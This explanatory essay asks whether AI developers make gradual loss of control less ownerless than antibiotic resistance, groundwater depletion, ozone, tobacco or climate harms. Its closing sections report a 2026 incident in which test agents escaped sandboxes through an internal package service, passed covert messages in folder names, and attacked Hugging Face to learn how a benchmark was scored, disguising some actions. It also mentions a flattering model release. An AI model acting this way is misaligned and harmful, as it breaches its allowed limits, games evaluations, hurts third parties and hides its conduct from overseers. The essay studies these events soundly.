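# Do AI developers make gradual loss of control less ownerless than antibiotic resistance or groundwater depletion?

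## What is an ownerless threat, and what would gradual loss of control to AI be?

A creeping crisis is a threat that grows over years and across borders, gives early warnings, and still gets less attention and action than it needs. Antibiotic resistance is a standard example, and groundwater depletion follows much the same course. Such threats are often ownerless, meaning that many people contribute to them but no person or institution has both the duty and the means to stop them. Some researchers warn that people could also lose control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) gradually, through many separate decisions by many users. AI seems different because a small number of companies build it, but it is not obvious that having known builders helps much if control is lost this way, and the answer depends partly on what it means to own a threat.

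### Creeping crises

The concept comes from research on crisis management, which long concentrated on "fast-burning" crises with a clear beginning and end. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, the political scientists Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) proposed a working definition of a slower kind, the creeping crisis. It threatens either values that most of a society holds or the systems that keep people alive, and it develops gradually in more than one place. Precursor events foreshadow it, political and societal attention to it varies, and authorities address it "impartially or insufficiently". "Impartially" looks like a slip for "partially". Their book of case studies, *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* (2021), repeats the phrase in its definition but then describes the response as partial or insufficient.

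The first element is slow build-up. Unlike an explosion, a creeping crisis has a long incubation period in which the potential for damage accumulates, and it may never have a clear start or finish. Boin and colleagues expect uneven growth, with quiet spells, bursts of acceleration, reversals, and tipping points at which gradual development turns sudden. The threat can also move between places and systems, as when mortgage trouble in the United States puts the euro at risk. Here they draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that a small fault in a complex system can stay hidden from the people who run it, and that close links between systems let the fault spread.

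Precursor events are smaller incidents that reveal an underlying problem before it arrives in full, such as a forest fire in the case of climate change or a privacy breach in the case of mass data collection. Because these incidents are usually manageable, crisis managers deal with them and attention moves on while the cause keeps growing.

Uneven attention matters because Boin and colleagues combine an objective view of crisis, as a real accumulation of danger, with a subjective view, on which there is no crisis until people share a sense of urgent threat. In a creeping crisis, the danger is greater than the shared sense of it. The 2021 book separates expert, media and political attention, which can rise and fall at different times. Specialists may therefore give warnings for years while politicians, who can deal with only a limited number of problems at once, do little.

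The last element is an insufficient response. A slow threat gives authorities time to act, which Boin and colleagues see as some ground for optimism, but authorities often use that time to treat symptoms. Societies also depend on the conditions that produce the threat, such as cheap antibiotics and global communication. A society may recognise a creeping crisis and still choose to live with it because removing the cause would cost too much in the short term.

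The 2020 article leaves ownership of creeping crises as an open research question, and the 2021 book offers part of an answer. Regulators and other risk professionals watch known risks and try to keep them from materialising, and crisis professionals take over if one does. A creeping crisis is neither an agreed risk nor a full-blown crisis, so it falls between the two groups, and Boin and colleagues describe its ownership as "ill defined". Politicians may have reason to leave it that way, since acting on a threat makes them its owners and exposes them to blame if things go wrong. In the book's chapter on antibiotic resistance, Alina Engström adds that observers can often point to an owner for a particular outbreak, but that efforts to assign blame for single events overlook the root causes.

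Ownership here means responsibility for responding to a threat, not for causing it. A threat can have a cause everyone can name and still lack an owner in Boin and colleagues' sense.

### Four kinds of owner

It therefore helps to split "owner" into four roles, which Boin and colleagues do not do. The *maker* created the thing that does the harm. The *controller* can still stop or change it. The *liable party* is whoever a court or regulator can punish or force to pay. The *mandate holder* is the institution whose job is to deal with the threat.

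Suppose the roots of a willow are growing into a drain that several houses share. The maker is a former resident who planted the tree thirty years ago and moved away. The controller is the present tenant, who has the garden and a saw. The liable party is the landlord, whom the neighbours can sue if a cellar floods. The town's drainage department holds the mandate, because it must keep the drain clear. Everyone in the street may know who planted the willow, but that doesn't help keep the drain clear, because she no longer has any right to enter the garden.

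Now suppose the landlord may not enter the garden until the lease ends, and the department may clear the pipe but not touch the tree. The landlord is responsible for damage he cannot prevent, and the tenant, who could prevent it, has no duty to. The department clears the same blockage every year, but the roots keep spreading.

A threat is *ownerless* when no actor is both answerable for it and able to act on it. Often only part of a threat is ownerless, and that part is the *ownership gap*. In the example, the department takes care of the blockages, and the gap is the tree. A lease clause obliging the tenant to prune the tree would close the gap, as would a legal power for the department to order him to fell it. Either measure would give one actor both the duty and the ability to act, without anyone having to find a new culprit.

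The test for any other threat has two steps. The first is to identify who is answerable for it, either because a court can make them pay or because an institution has given them the task of dealing with it. The second is to ask whether that same actor can stop or reduce the harm, directly or by giving orders to whoever controls it. Having created the source of the threat counts only to the extent that it brings control, liability or a mandate.

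### Gradual loss of control

Gradual loss of control is the step-by-step transfer of decisions and influence from people to AI systems until people can no longer take them back. This definition is closest to the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, which have served human interests partly because they needed human work and thought. People would end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative form from an absolute one. In the relative form, people's share of influence shrinks but they may stay wealthy, so the loss could look like prosperity for a long time. In the absolute form, people struggle to meet basic needs.

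A year earlier, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had described a related path. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls it the accumulative hypothesis: a long series of less severe disruptions wears down the resilience of the global system "until some stressor event triggers unrecoverable collapse". In her example, manipulation, insecurity, mass surveillance, economic instability and other harms build up until a cyberattack on power grids brings the system to its tipping point. Her path depends on a triggering event and includes harms that criminals and governments inflict with AI. The definition above follows Kulveit and colleagues more closely because their account requires no triggering event and concerns influence itself.

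Both accounts contrast with a sudden takeover, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis. In that scenario, a system far more capable than people pursues its own goals and overrides human control in an abrupt, large-scale event. Gradual loss of control may involve no such event and no such system because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, it can occur while each AI system follows its instructions.

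*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of control only when realistic means of restoring human influence are permanently absent. Dependence on AI or a temporary handover of decisions is not enough. A company that lets software choose its suppliers, for example, has not lost control in this sense if it could go back to choosing them itself. This threshold keeps the concept from covering every use of automation, but it works poorly as a warning, because nobody can confirm that a loss is permanent while there is still time to reverse it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar worry that people might notice the subtle decline in control only after they have ceded authority. It also calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, so the concept is not yet settled even among researchers who take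 it seriously.

A more basic objection concerns the assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, finds this assumption, stated or tacit, in accounts such as those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. If progress stalled well short of human ability in most fields, people would remain necessary and the argument of Kulveit and colleagues would lose much of its force. Gradual loss of control is a hypothesis about where present incentives could lead, whereas rising antibiotic resistance is an observed trend.

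If the hypothesis is right, the threat would fit most of the definition of a creeping crisis. People's influence over their own society is a widely shared value, and the transfer would be slow and would cross borders. It is doubtful that there would be recognizable precursor events, because a delegated decision that turns out well does not look like a warning. Chatham House (2026), a policy institute in London, is pessimistic about the response to AI in general. It says that countries pursuing growth resist regulatory friction, that geopolitical rivals cannot trust one another to limit military uses, and that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only once inaction has become too harmful. That could be too late to prevent a loss that is by definition permanent. Boin and colleagues did not write with this threat in mind. One of the eight case studies in their book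 deals with the mass collection of personal data, but none deals with loss of control to AI.

### Known builders and dispersed use

A *developer* is the organisation that trains an AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well. A *deployer* (called an "operator" in some laws) is the organisation or person that puts an AI system to use, such as a bank that screens loan applications with it. Many deployers use a model over the internet while it runs on computers that the developer manages, so the developer can change the model or cut off access. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the trained weights. Anyone with suitable computers can run or alter it without the developer, who cannot recall the copies.

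The developer makes the model in both arrangements. But the developer of an open-weight model no longer controls other people's copies, and even when the model stays on the developer's computers, the deployer decides which tasks to hand over to it.

Two claims about ownership start from these facts. One is that AI has builders who can answer for it. Bacteria evolve on their own, but an advanced model exists only because an identifiable organisation chose to train it. That organisation has managers and assets, and a legislature can impose duties on it. Engström's account of why antibiotic resistance lacks an owner partly supports this claim. It cites the natural origins of resistance, its global character and its many manifestations. The first reason does not apply to AI, but the other two do, and antibiotics also have identifiable manufacturers. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes near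 this claim by placing duties directly on providers of general-purpose models. But a duty to assess or document a model is much narrower than responsibility for everything that society later hands over to it.

The rival claim is that the harm would come from dispersed use, through many small handovers of decisions that deployers usually have good reason to make. Kulveit and colleagues come closest to this position. They argue that people and institutions "following their local incentives" could cause the loss without any deliberate action by AI systems, and that methods for making each system follow its designers' intentions are not enough to prevent it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also describes the loss as a build-up of local and often rational delegations, and adds that humanity as a whole has "no defined locus of authority". If so, there is no mandate holder either. Kasirzadeh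 compares the process to greenhouse gas emissions, each of them minor, and notes that no single AI application need be an immediate existential threat. On this view, the developer is in much the same position as the person who planted the willow.

The two claims can both be accurate, since one is mainly about who made the models and the other about who decides how to use them. The disagreement is over whether developers have enough control over later use, or could face enough liability for it, to reduce the total effect of what deployers do. Kulveit and colleagues also give developers a part in the problem. They note that AI companies have a commercial reason to oppose some forms of regulation, and they list mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among the possible remedies.

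None of these works compares AI with antibiotic resistance or groundwater depletion in terms of ownership. Kasirzadeh draws parallels with emissions and nuclear arsenals to show how small additions accumulate, not to address who is responsible for them. Kulveit and colleagues write mostly about incentives. Boin and colleagues write about ownership, but not about AI developers.

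## Have slow harms with known makers been easier to control?

Identifiable companies make the products behind several slow, cross-border harms, and knowing who they are has helped control some of those harms. The clearest success is protecting the ozone layer, since governments ended nearly all production of the chemicals that were damaging it. Cigarettes and fossil fuels also have known makers, but smoking in the United States took decades to fall, and Boulder, Colorado, is still waiting for a trial of the climate suit it filed in 2018. Antibiotic resistance belongs in the comparison too, because identifiable companies make the drugs that drive it.

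### Antibiotic resistance and groundwater

The Access to Medicine Foundation, a non-profit that rates drug companies, assessed 25 of them for its 2026 benchmark on antimicrobial resistance (AMR), a term that covers fungi and other microbes as well as bacteria. The 25 were seven large research companies, ten generic manufacturers and eight smaller firms (Ezeobi, 2026, *AMR Benchmark Finds Progress Against Superbugs but Urges Faster Action*). Regulators license each drug and registered doctors prescribe it, yet Engström concluded in 2021 that resistance lacked an owner.

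Much of the explanation is biological. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and spares any that carry a protective trait, and the survivors multiply. Companies make the drug, but the resistant bacteria evolve in patients, farm animals and waste water after the sale. Licensing does little about this because regulators assess whether a drug is safe and works for the patient who takes it, while resistance depends on how much of it everybody takes.

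*Analyzing antimicrobial resistance as a series of collective action problems* (Weldon, Liddell and colleagues, 2024) treats the effectiveness of antibiotics as a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard to keep anyone from using it and each use can leave less for others. Even a correct prescription may use some of it up. *Antimicrobial Resistance as a Global Health Crisis* (Baekkeskov, Rubin and colleagues, 2020) adds that the benefit of taking an antibiotic is local while the harm is global, so each user and each country has a weak incentive to hold back.

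Antibiotics also have a great many users. Consumption rose by 65 per cent between 2000 and 2015 in the 76 countries covered by Baekkeskov and colleagues. Their figures for livestock run from at least 60,000 tonnes a year to as much as 200,000, which shows how poorly this use has been measured. Many countries regulate antibiotic sales, but with few exceptions they apply the rules poorly, as the Eastern Mediterranean office of the World Health Organization (WHO) acknowledges in *Antimicrobial resistance: no financing, no progress*. In the survey behind WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026), 63 per cent of countries reported having guidelines on appropriate use, and only a little over half reported having systems to monitor consumption.

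Authority over antibiotics is as dispersed as their use. Health ministries usually have little say over farms, and agriculture ministries have little over hospitals. According to Engström, few authorities have either the desire or the competence to respond with full force. Globally, WHO shares responsibility with the UN food and environment agencies and the World Organisation for Animal Health. *AMR Awareness Week*, an opinion article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, complains that "none has taken the lead". That is a little unfair, since WHO leads the work on human health and hosts the four organisations' joint secretariat. But WHO cannot compel a government to restrict antibiotics and has no authority over the companies that sell them.

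Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, estimated that resistance caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and was associated with 4.71 million. The smaller figure is the number of deaths that would have been avoided if drugs had worked against every resistant infection, and the larger is the number that would have been avoided if those infections had not occurred. Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five and rose by more than 80 per cent among people aged 70 and over. The central forecast for 2050 is 1.91 million deaths caused by resistance and 8.22 million associated with it.

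In a declaration adopted in September 2024, the United Nations General Assembly pledged to cut deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10 per cent by 2030, from 4.95 million in 2019. According to WHO's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), governments also agreed that at least 70 per cent of the antibiotics people take should come from a group WHO recommends for more appropriate use, and that 80 per cent of countries should be able to test for resistance. Obinna (2026), in *AMR*, mentions two further aims: funded national plans in at least 60 per cent of countries, and $100 million to get work started. The death target applies to the whole world, so no single government can be shown to have missed it.

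WHO's member states have since adopted a new global action plan for 2026 to 2036 (WHO, *The World Health Assembly adopts updated Global Action Plan on Antimicrobial Resistance*, 2026). Obinna reports that ministers expect to launch it in Abuja on 6–8 December 2026, along with an independent panel on evidence. In the 2026 survey, 173 countries told WHO that they had a national plan, up from 79 in 2017, but only 22 per cent reported both the necessary funding and full implementation.

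Drug companies could develop more new antibiotics, but the large ones are doing less of this. Their pipeline shrank from 92 projects in 2021 to 60 in 2026, according to Sabiiti (2026), in *Global Report Warns of Major Antibiotic Access Gaps in Africa*. Naghavi and colleagues estimated that a better pipeline against one major class of bacteria could avert 11.1 million deaths from resistance between 2025 and 2050, while better care of severe infections and better access to existing antibiotics could avert 92 million deaths over the same period. Health systems control most of that care and access. Some people also need more antibiotics, so a company that simply sold less would slow resistance in some places and leave people to die of treatable infections in others.

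Groundwater depletion has even more visible contributors, since a well stays in one place and usually has an owner. *Rapid groundwater decline and some cases of recovery in aquifers globally* (2024), by Jasechko and colleagues, used records from about 170,000 monitoring wells and found that declines had sped up over four decades in 30 per cent of the regional aquifers studied. Each pumper controls one well, and in many places nobody controls the total. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whose work Weldon and colleagues build on, described an exception in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Raymond Basin near Los Angeles, pumpers accepted proportional cuts in the 1940s under a court's supervision, and an appointed watermaster checked that they complied. The pumpers were already known, and the agreement added a limit on the total and someone to enforce it.

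### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that these gases would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Huge numbers of people used the products, but a few chemical companies made the gases, and DuPont, an American company, produced about a quarter of the world's supply.

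The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited production and trade but did not regulate individual users. It first required industrial countries to halve their CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, by 1996 for industrial countries and by 2010 for developing ones. The treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, and from the early 1990s a fund paid developing countries' costs of switching. Expert panels reported regularly on the ozone layer and possible replacements, and governments tightened the limits in response. The 2022 scientific assessment by the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme found the phase-out nearly 99 per cent complete. It projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

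CFC makers could comply because they had substitutes to sell. DuPont had resisted controls for years, but it began supporting international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Refrigerator buyers hardly noticed the change. Some of the substitutes turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

Liability played almost no part in this success. Nobody had to prove whose gas had caused a particular skin cancer, and the producers did not compensate the victims. The treaty worked by ending production, so there was no new gas to leak out of refrigerators. The main lapse came after 2012, when emissions of one banned CFC rose unexpectedly. The makers were unknown for a few years, until atmospheric measurements pointed to eastern China as the source of much of the increase. The Chinese government acted against illegal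 producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back.

*At the UN, world leaders are negotiating the biggest health issue*, an article in The Conversation by a researcher who works on global health agreements, recommends applying lessons from the Montreal Protocol to antibiotic resistance. It suggests a single unifying goal, which seems sensible, but bacteria adapt to replacement drugs too. Baekkeskov and colleagues note that resistance to tetracycline, introduced in 1950, took nine years to appear, whereas resistance to ceftaroline, introduced in 2010, took less than one.

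### Tobacco

It was always clear who made cigarettes, and the danger was well established by the mid-twentieth century. The epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and the US Surgeon General endorsed the link in 1964. From 1954, smokers and their families filed hundreds of lawsuits, but for about forty years the companies paid no damages. The companies argued that plaintiffs could not show that smoking had caused a particular smoker's cancer, and that smokers had chosen to take the risk.

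The states avoided both arguments. Beginning with Mississippi in 1994, they sued to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. A state had not chosen to smoke, and it could prove its costs with statistics for a whole population, without proving what had caused any one patient's illness. In the Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998, the four largest manufacturers, which sold nearly all the cigarettes in the country, agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in advertising. The other four states had already reached their own settlements.

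It is harder to say how much the settlement achieved. The big companies raised their prices by about 45 cents a pack almost immediately, so smokers paid for much of the settlement, although higher prices also persuade some people to quit. The annual payments rise and fall with cigarette sales, which gives the states a financial interest in the industry they sued. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965, 24 per cent in 1998 and fewer than 12 per cent in 2022. Most of the decline came before the settlement, and taxes and bans on indoor smoking contributed to the rest.

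The settlement also did not require changes to cigarettes themselves. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the Food and Drug Administration had no authority over tobacco, and Congress did not grant that authority until 2009. Smoking still kills about 480,000 Americans a year. Progress has been slow and incomplete, even though four companies dominated the industry and the medical evidence was overwhelming.

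### Fossil fuels

Climate change comes from the daily activity of billions of people, but fairly few companies supplied the fuel. *Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions to fossil fuel and cement producers* (Heede, 2014) uses production records to trace 63 per cent of the industrial carbon dioxide and methane emitted between 1751 and 2010 to 90 producers. Fifty were investor-owned companies, 31 were state-owned companies, and the rest were state industries of countries such as the former Soviet Union. Half of the traced emissions date from after 1986.

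Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin (2025) linked individual fossil fuel producers to economic damage in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*. They ran a climate model with and without one company's emissions, including those from customers burning its fuel. They translated the temperature difference into extreme heat in each region and used past data to estimate the resulting economic losses. For Chevron, they estimated losses of between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion from 1991 to 2020.

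Lawyers could use such a figure, but it would not be enough on its own. The calculation removes Chevron's emissions without accounting for fuel that another supplier might have sold instead. It also estimates losses for whole economies, while a court usually considers the losses of a particular plaintiff.

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, below a lake that melting glaciers have enlarged. In 2015 he sued the German power company RWE, which has never run a power station in Peru. He asked it to pay 0.47 per cent of the cost of flood protection, in line with its share of historical emissions. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm, Germany, dismissed the claim because its experts put the chance of a flood reaching the house within 30 years at about 1 per cent. The judges considered that danger too small, so they never had to decide whether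 RWE's emissions had contributed to it. The court also held that a large emitter could in principle be liable for climate harm abroad, regardless of distance, but nobody has yet won damages there on that basis.

In the United States, the argument has mostly been about who may decide. Boulder's city and county governments sued ExxonMobil and Suncor Energy in 2018, alleging that the companies had concealed the dangers of their products. The companies reply that federal law governs pollution that crosses state borders. The Supreme Court heard arguments on 5 October 2026, and a ruling is unlikely before spring 2027, according to Aspen Public Radio's *SCOTUS hears arguments on whether Colorado or federal court should hear Boulder* (2026). Only eight justices are taking part, and a tie would let the suit proceed, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block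 major climate-change lawsuit*. National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* notes that the court may instead find that it has no jurisdiction yet and leave the larger questions for later.

New York instead passed a law in 2024 that held large fossil-fuel producers strictly liable, without proof of carelessness, and demanded $75 billion from them over 25 years. A federal judge struck it down on 31 August 2026. *New York's plan to charge fossil-fuel producers $75B for climate change damages* (Levy, 2026) reports the judge's objection that the state was seeking damages for conduct "nearly everywhere on Earth". A second federal ruling went against the law in September, and the state has appealed both rulings, according to Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions Striking Down New York’s Climate Change* (2026).

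The first of these rulings illustrates an ownership gap. The court reasoned that Congress had given decisions about greenhouse gases to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and that this blocks state law even if the agency declines to regulate. The EPA has rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the basis for regulating them. The companies are therefore known, but the state may not make them pay, and the agency that could control their emissions has given up doing so.

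Other suits have moved forward in state courts. OPB's *Multnomah County's billion-dollar climate accountability lawsuit a step closer to trial* (2026) reported in early November that an Oregon judge had refused to dismiss the county's claim for nearly $52 billion. In Washington State, oil companies lost a bid for a quick appeal on 24 November in a case brought by two Native American tribes, according to Adlin's *Oil Titans Lose Quick Appeal Bid In Wash. Tribal Climate Case* (2026). These rulings are procedural, and even a victory for Boulder would not require anyone to extract less oil. The county's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the suit "is not an effort to reduce emissions".

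Campaigners in Norway sued the state instead. On 13 November 2026 the Norwegian Supreme Court ruled that the government had wrongly approved several North Sea oil and gas projects, because it had not properly assessed the emissions from burning the fuel. Offshore Energy's *Europe sends mixed signals on fossil fuels* (2026) points out that the companies' licences do not lapse automatically. The energy ministry has to reconsider the approvals, and it can either stop the projects or approve them again.

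### When known makers helped

Some explanations for success fit the five cases better than others, but five cases are too few to rank them, and favourable conditions tend to occur together. For instance, governments found it easier to agree on strict ozone rules because replacements for CFCs were expected soon.

Having few makers clearly helps, since four tobacco companies can sign a settlement that several million farmers could not. But it doesn't explain much on its own, because the tobacco industry was just as concentrated during the forty years when it paid nothing. Ninety producers seems a manageable number, but many are state companies or governments, and the judge in the New York case held that foreign-affairs law would bar the state from charging foreign producers.

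Whether substitutes are available seems to matter more. Refrigerators kept running without CFCs, but hospitals cannot do without antibiotics, and modern economies still depend on fossil fuels. The European Union recently gave fossil fuel importers two more years to comply with its methane rules, amid concern about energy security and industrial competitiveness. Tobacco is an odd case because a society can do without cigarettes, but an addicted smoker finds it hard to.

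Proof of individual harm was decisive only where people relied on the courts. At the Boulder hearing, Justice Elena Kagan asked whether federal law should have blocked the tobacco suits as well. The companies' lawyer answered that smokers had suffered injury "quite directly" (Woodruff, 2026, *Will Boulder's climate lawsuit proceed?*). He has a point, because a smoker inhales the defendant's product and a Colorado homeowner does not. But the tobacco companies had spent decades denying even that link in individual cases, and the states got past them by proving harm to populations. Harm from antibiotic resistance would be harder still to prove in court, because a patient with a resistant infection may never have taken the drug that bred it and could not say which of many thousands of prescriptions was to blame.

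The delay between exposure and claim works against everybody except the maker. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning. The tobacco settlement came 48 years after Doll and Hill's warning, by which time many of the early victims were dead. Boulder has spent eight years arguing about which law applies to its fossil fuel case, while the gases from past decades stay in the atmosphere. A payment at the end of such a process may be fair, but it comes too late to prevent the harm.

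Bodies with a mandate made the most difference when they could limit total production or use. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could lower the production limit when evidence of the harm got worse, and the watermaster in the Raymond Basin could check whether each pumper stayed within an agreed share. WHO can publish targets for antibiotic use but cannot enforce them. In the United States, a new administration discarded the existing mandate on climate policy.

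These cases give the claim about AI developers some support. Identifying the makers helped most when regulating them reduced the harm from everyone who used their product, as the production limits on CFCs did. Where the makers could only pay, or could influence only a small part of later use, identifying them raised some money but left much of the harm in place. AI developers would resemble the CFC producers only if they could still limit what other people do with a model after its release.

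## Who builds advanced AI, and how much can they control?

A developer that hosts a model on its own computers can limit what other people do with it after release. DuPont, by contrast, could not alter the gas in a refrigerator already in someone's kitchen. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a government that wants to change how people use them knows whom to approach. This is the best argument that AI has owners, but it applies only to hosted models.

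### A short list of builders

Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI train frontier models, the most capable of their time, in the United States. In September 2026 these five and the chip company Nvidia signed a nonbinding agreement with the White House on developing AI responsibly, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). China's leading developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and France has Mistral. A looser definition would add a few companies to these ten developers, but the list would still be far shorter than Heede's 90 fossil fuel and cement producers.

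Few organisations can afford the computing power needed to build advanced AI. Training a frontier model occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues catalogued 500 large computer systems for AI. Companies owned about 80 per cent of the systems' combined computing power, up from 40 per cent in 2019, and about three quarters of the total was in the United States.

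Businesses also buy from few suppliers. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated at the end of 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models. Both estimates are now about a year old or more, and both have other weaknesses. The catalogue covered only a minority of the world's capacity, and Menlo Ventures owns a stake in Anthropic.

### What hosting allows

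Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can log requests and answers and link them to an account. The developer's usage rules forbid certain purposes, and it can close the accounts of people who break them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had caught a hacking group, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, using its Claude models against about thirty organisations. It closed the group's accounts and notified affected organisations.

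Developers also screen requests automatically. OpenAI uses classifiers, programs that flag requests that look dangerous, to stop some cybersecurity tasks before they reach its models. It gives the models standing instructions to stay within their task, and customers can have a second model review risky steps. In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says that the instructions and surrounding software in its coding product can cut a model's tendency to break into systems outside its task to less than one per cent of the baseline. The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in the result.

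Screening can also block legitimate users. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, suffered a cyberattack in July 2026 and tried to analyse it with commercial models. The models' filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own machines.

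Developers can update a hosted model for every user within days. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and three days later it began restoring the earlier version. Withdrawing a model altogether is harder once people rely on it, even when the developer has the technical means. That August OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced a successor, but after users complained, it brought the model back for paying users within days. Boin and colleagues describe the same kind of dependence in creeping crises.

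Hosting also lets a developer observe people delegating tasks on a scale that hardly anyone else can. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that the share of Claude conversations in which users delegated a complete task had risen from 27 to 39 per cent in about eight months. Regular figures of this kind from all the large developers could give early warning of a gradual loss of control, but they would not show whether people had lost the ability to do the tasks they delegated.

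The records also have gaps, some of them deliberate. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no record of their requests. According to *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, OpenAI's research agents took 53 images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT and copied them to outside websites. OpenAI could not tell the affected users because it had removed the link between the images and their accounts to protect privacy.

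### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack Hugging Face was trying to analyse came from OpenAI, which did not know it at the time. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do, and it ran them in closed environments meant to have no direct internet access. The models worked as agents, carrying out long series of actions without a person directing each step.

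Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks searched their surroundings for another way to get a passing score. They found Artifactory, an internal service for installing software packages, and used flaws in it to reach the internet. They also left messages for one another in the names of its folders.

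OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine what the agents had done. Staff of METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research reported the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

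The break-in ran from 11 to 13 July. Agents had found Hugging Face users' login credentials in public places, and one agent uploaded a dataset built to make Hugging Face's servers reveal their own files, including more credentials. Agents then ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, running without its usual cybersecurity filters.

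### How the two companies found the source

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July. Its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events and knew that an AI system had carried out the attack, but they did not know whose system it was. They could not tell whether somebody had tricked a hosted model into the attack or was running an open-weight one. OpenAI contacted them the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

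On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's own network, with no sign of a connection to Hugging Face. Investigators traced the activity to an outside storage account where agents had kept files, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials there. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them, but Hugging Face had already cancelled two while cleaning up after the attack. Hugging Face had also come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account. OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible and said so publicly on 21 July. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls the exchange about the credentials his favourite detail.

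Neither company could have worked this out alone. Hugging Face had detailed traces of an attacker it could not name, and OpenAI had logs of its agents but did not know there was a victim. They also needed some luck, because OpenAI says the activity behind the 19 July alert was not part of the chain of events that led to the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's own network alone, the company might have taken much longer to find out.

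The company had earlier chances to intervene. Agents began leaving one another notes in Artifactory on 12 May, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after Artifactory crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access. They took the service offline, fixed what they had found, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet grasp the significance of the messages between agents. People often miss the significance of precursor events, as Boin and colleagues point out, but here a single company had the means to stop the tests.

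Knowing who built the models did not fully explain the attack either. METR's staff and their Redwood colleague spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from what they published, though the investigators thought it had been very forthcoming. The records were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7 per cent of the records contained actions that agents had disguised on a small scale. METR proposes a fuller kind of inquiry, which The Decoder says could include tracing misbehaviour to the particular training runs that reinforced it.

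### Traces without a victim

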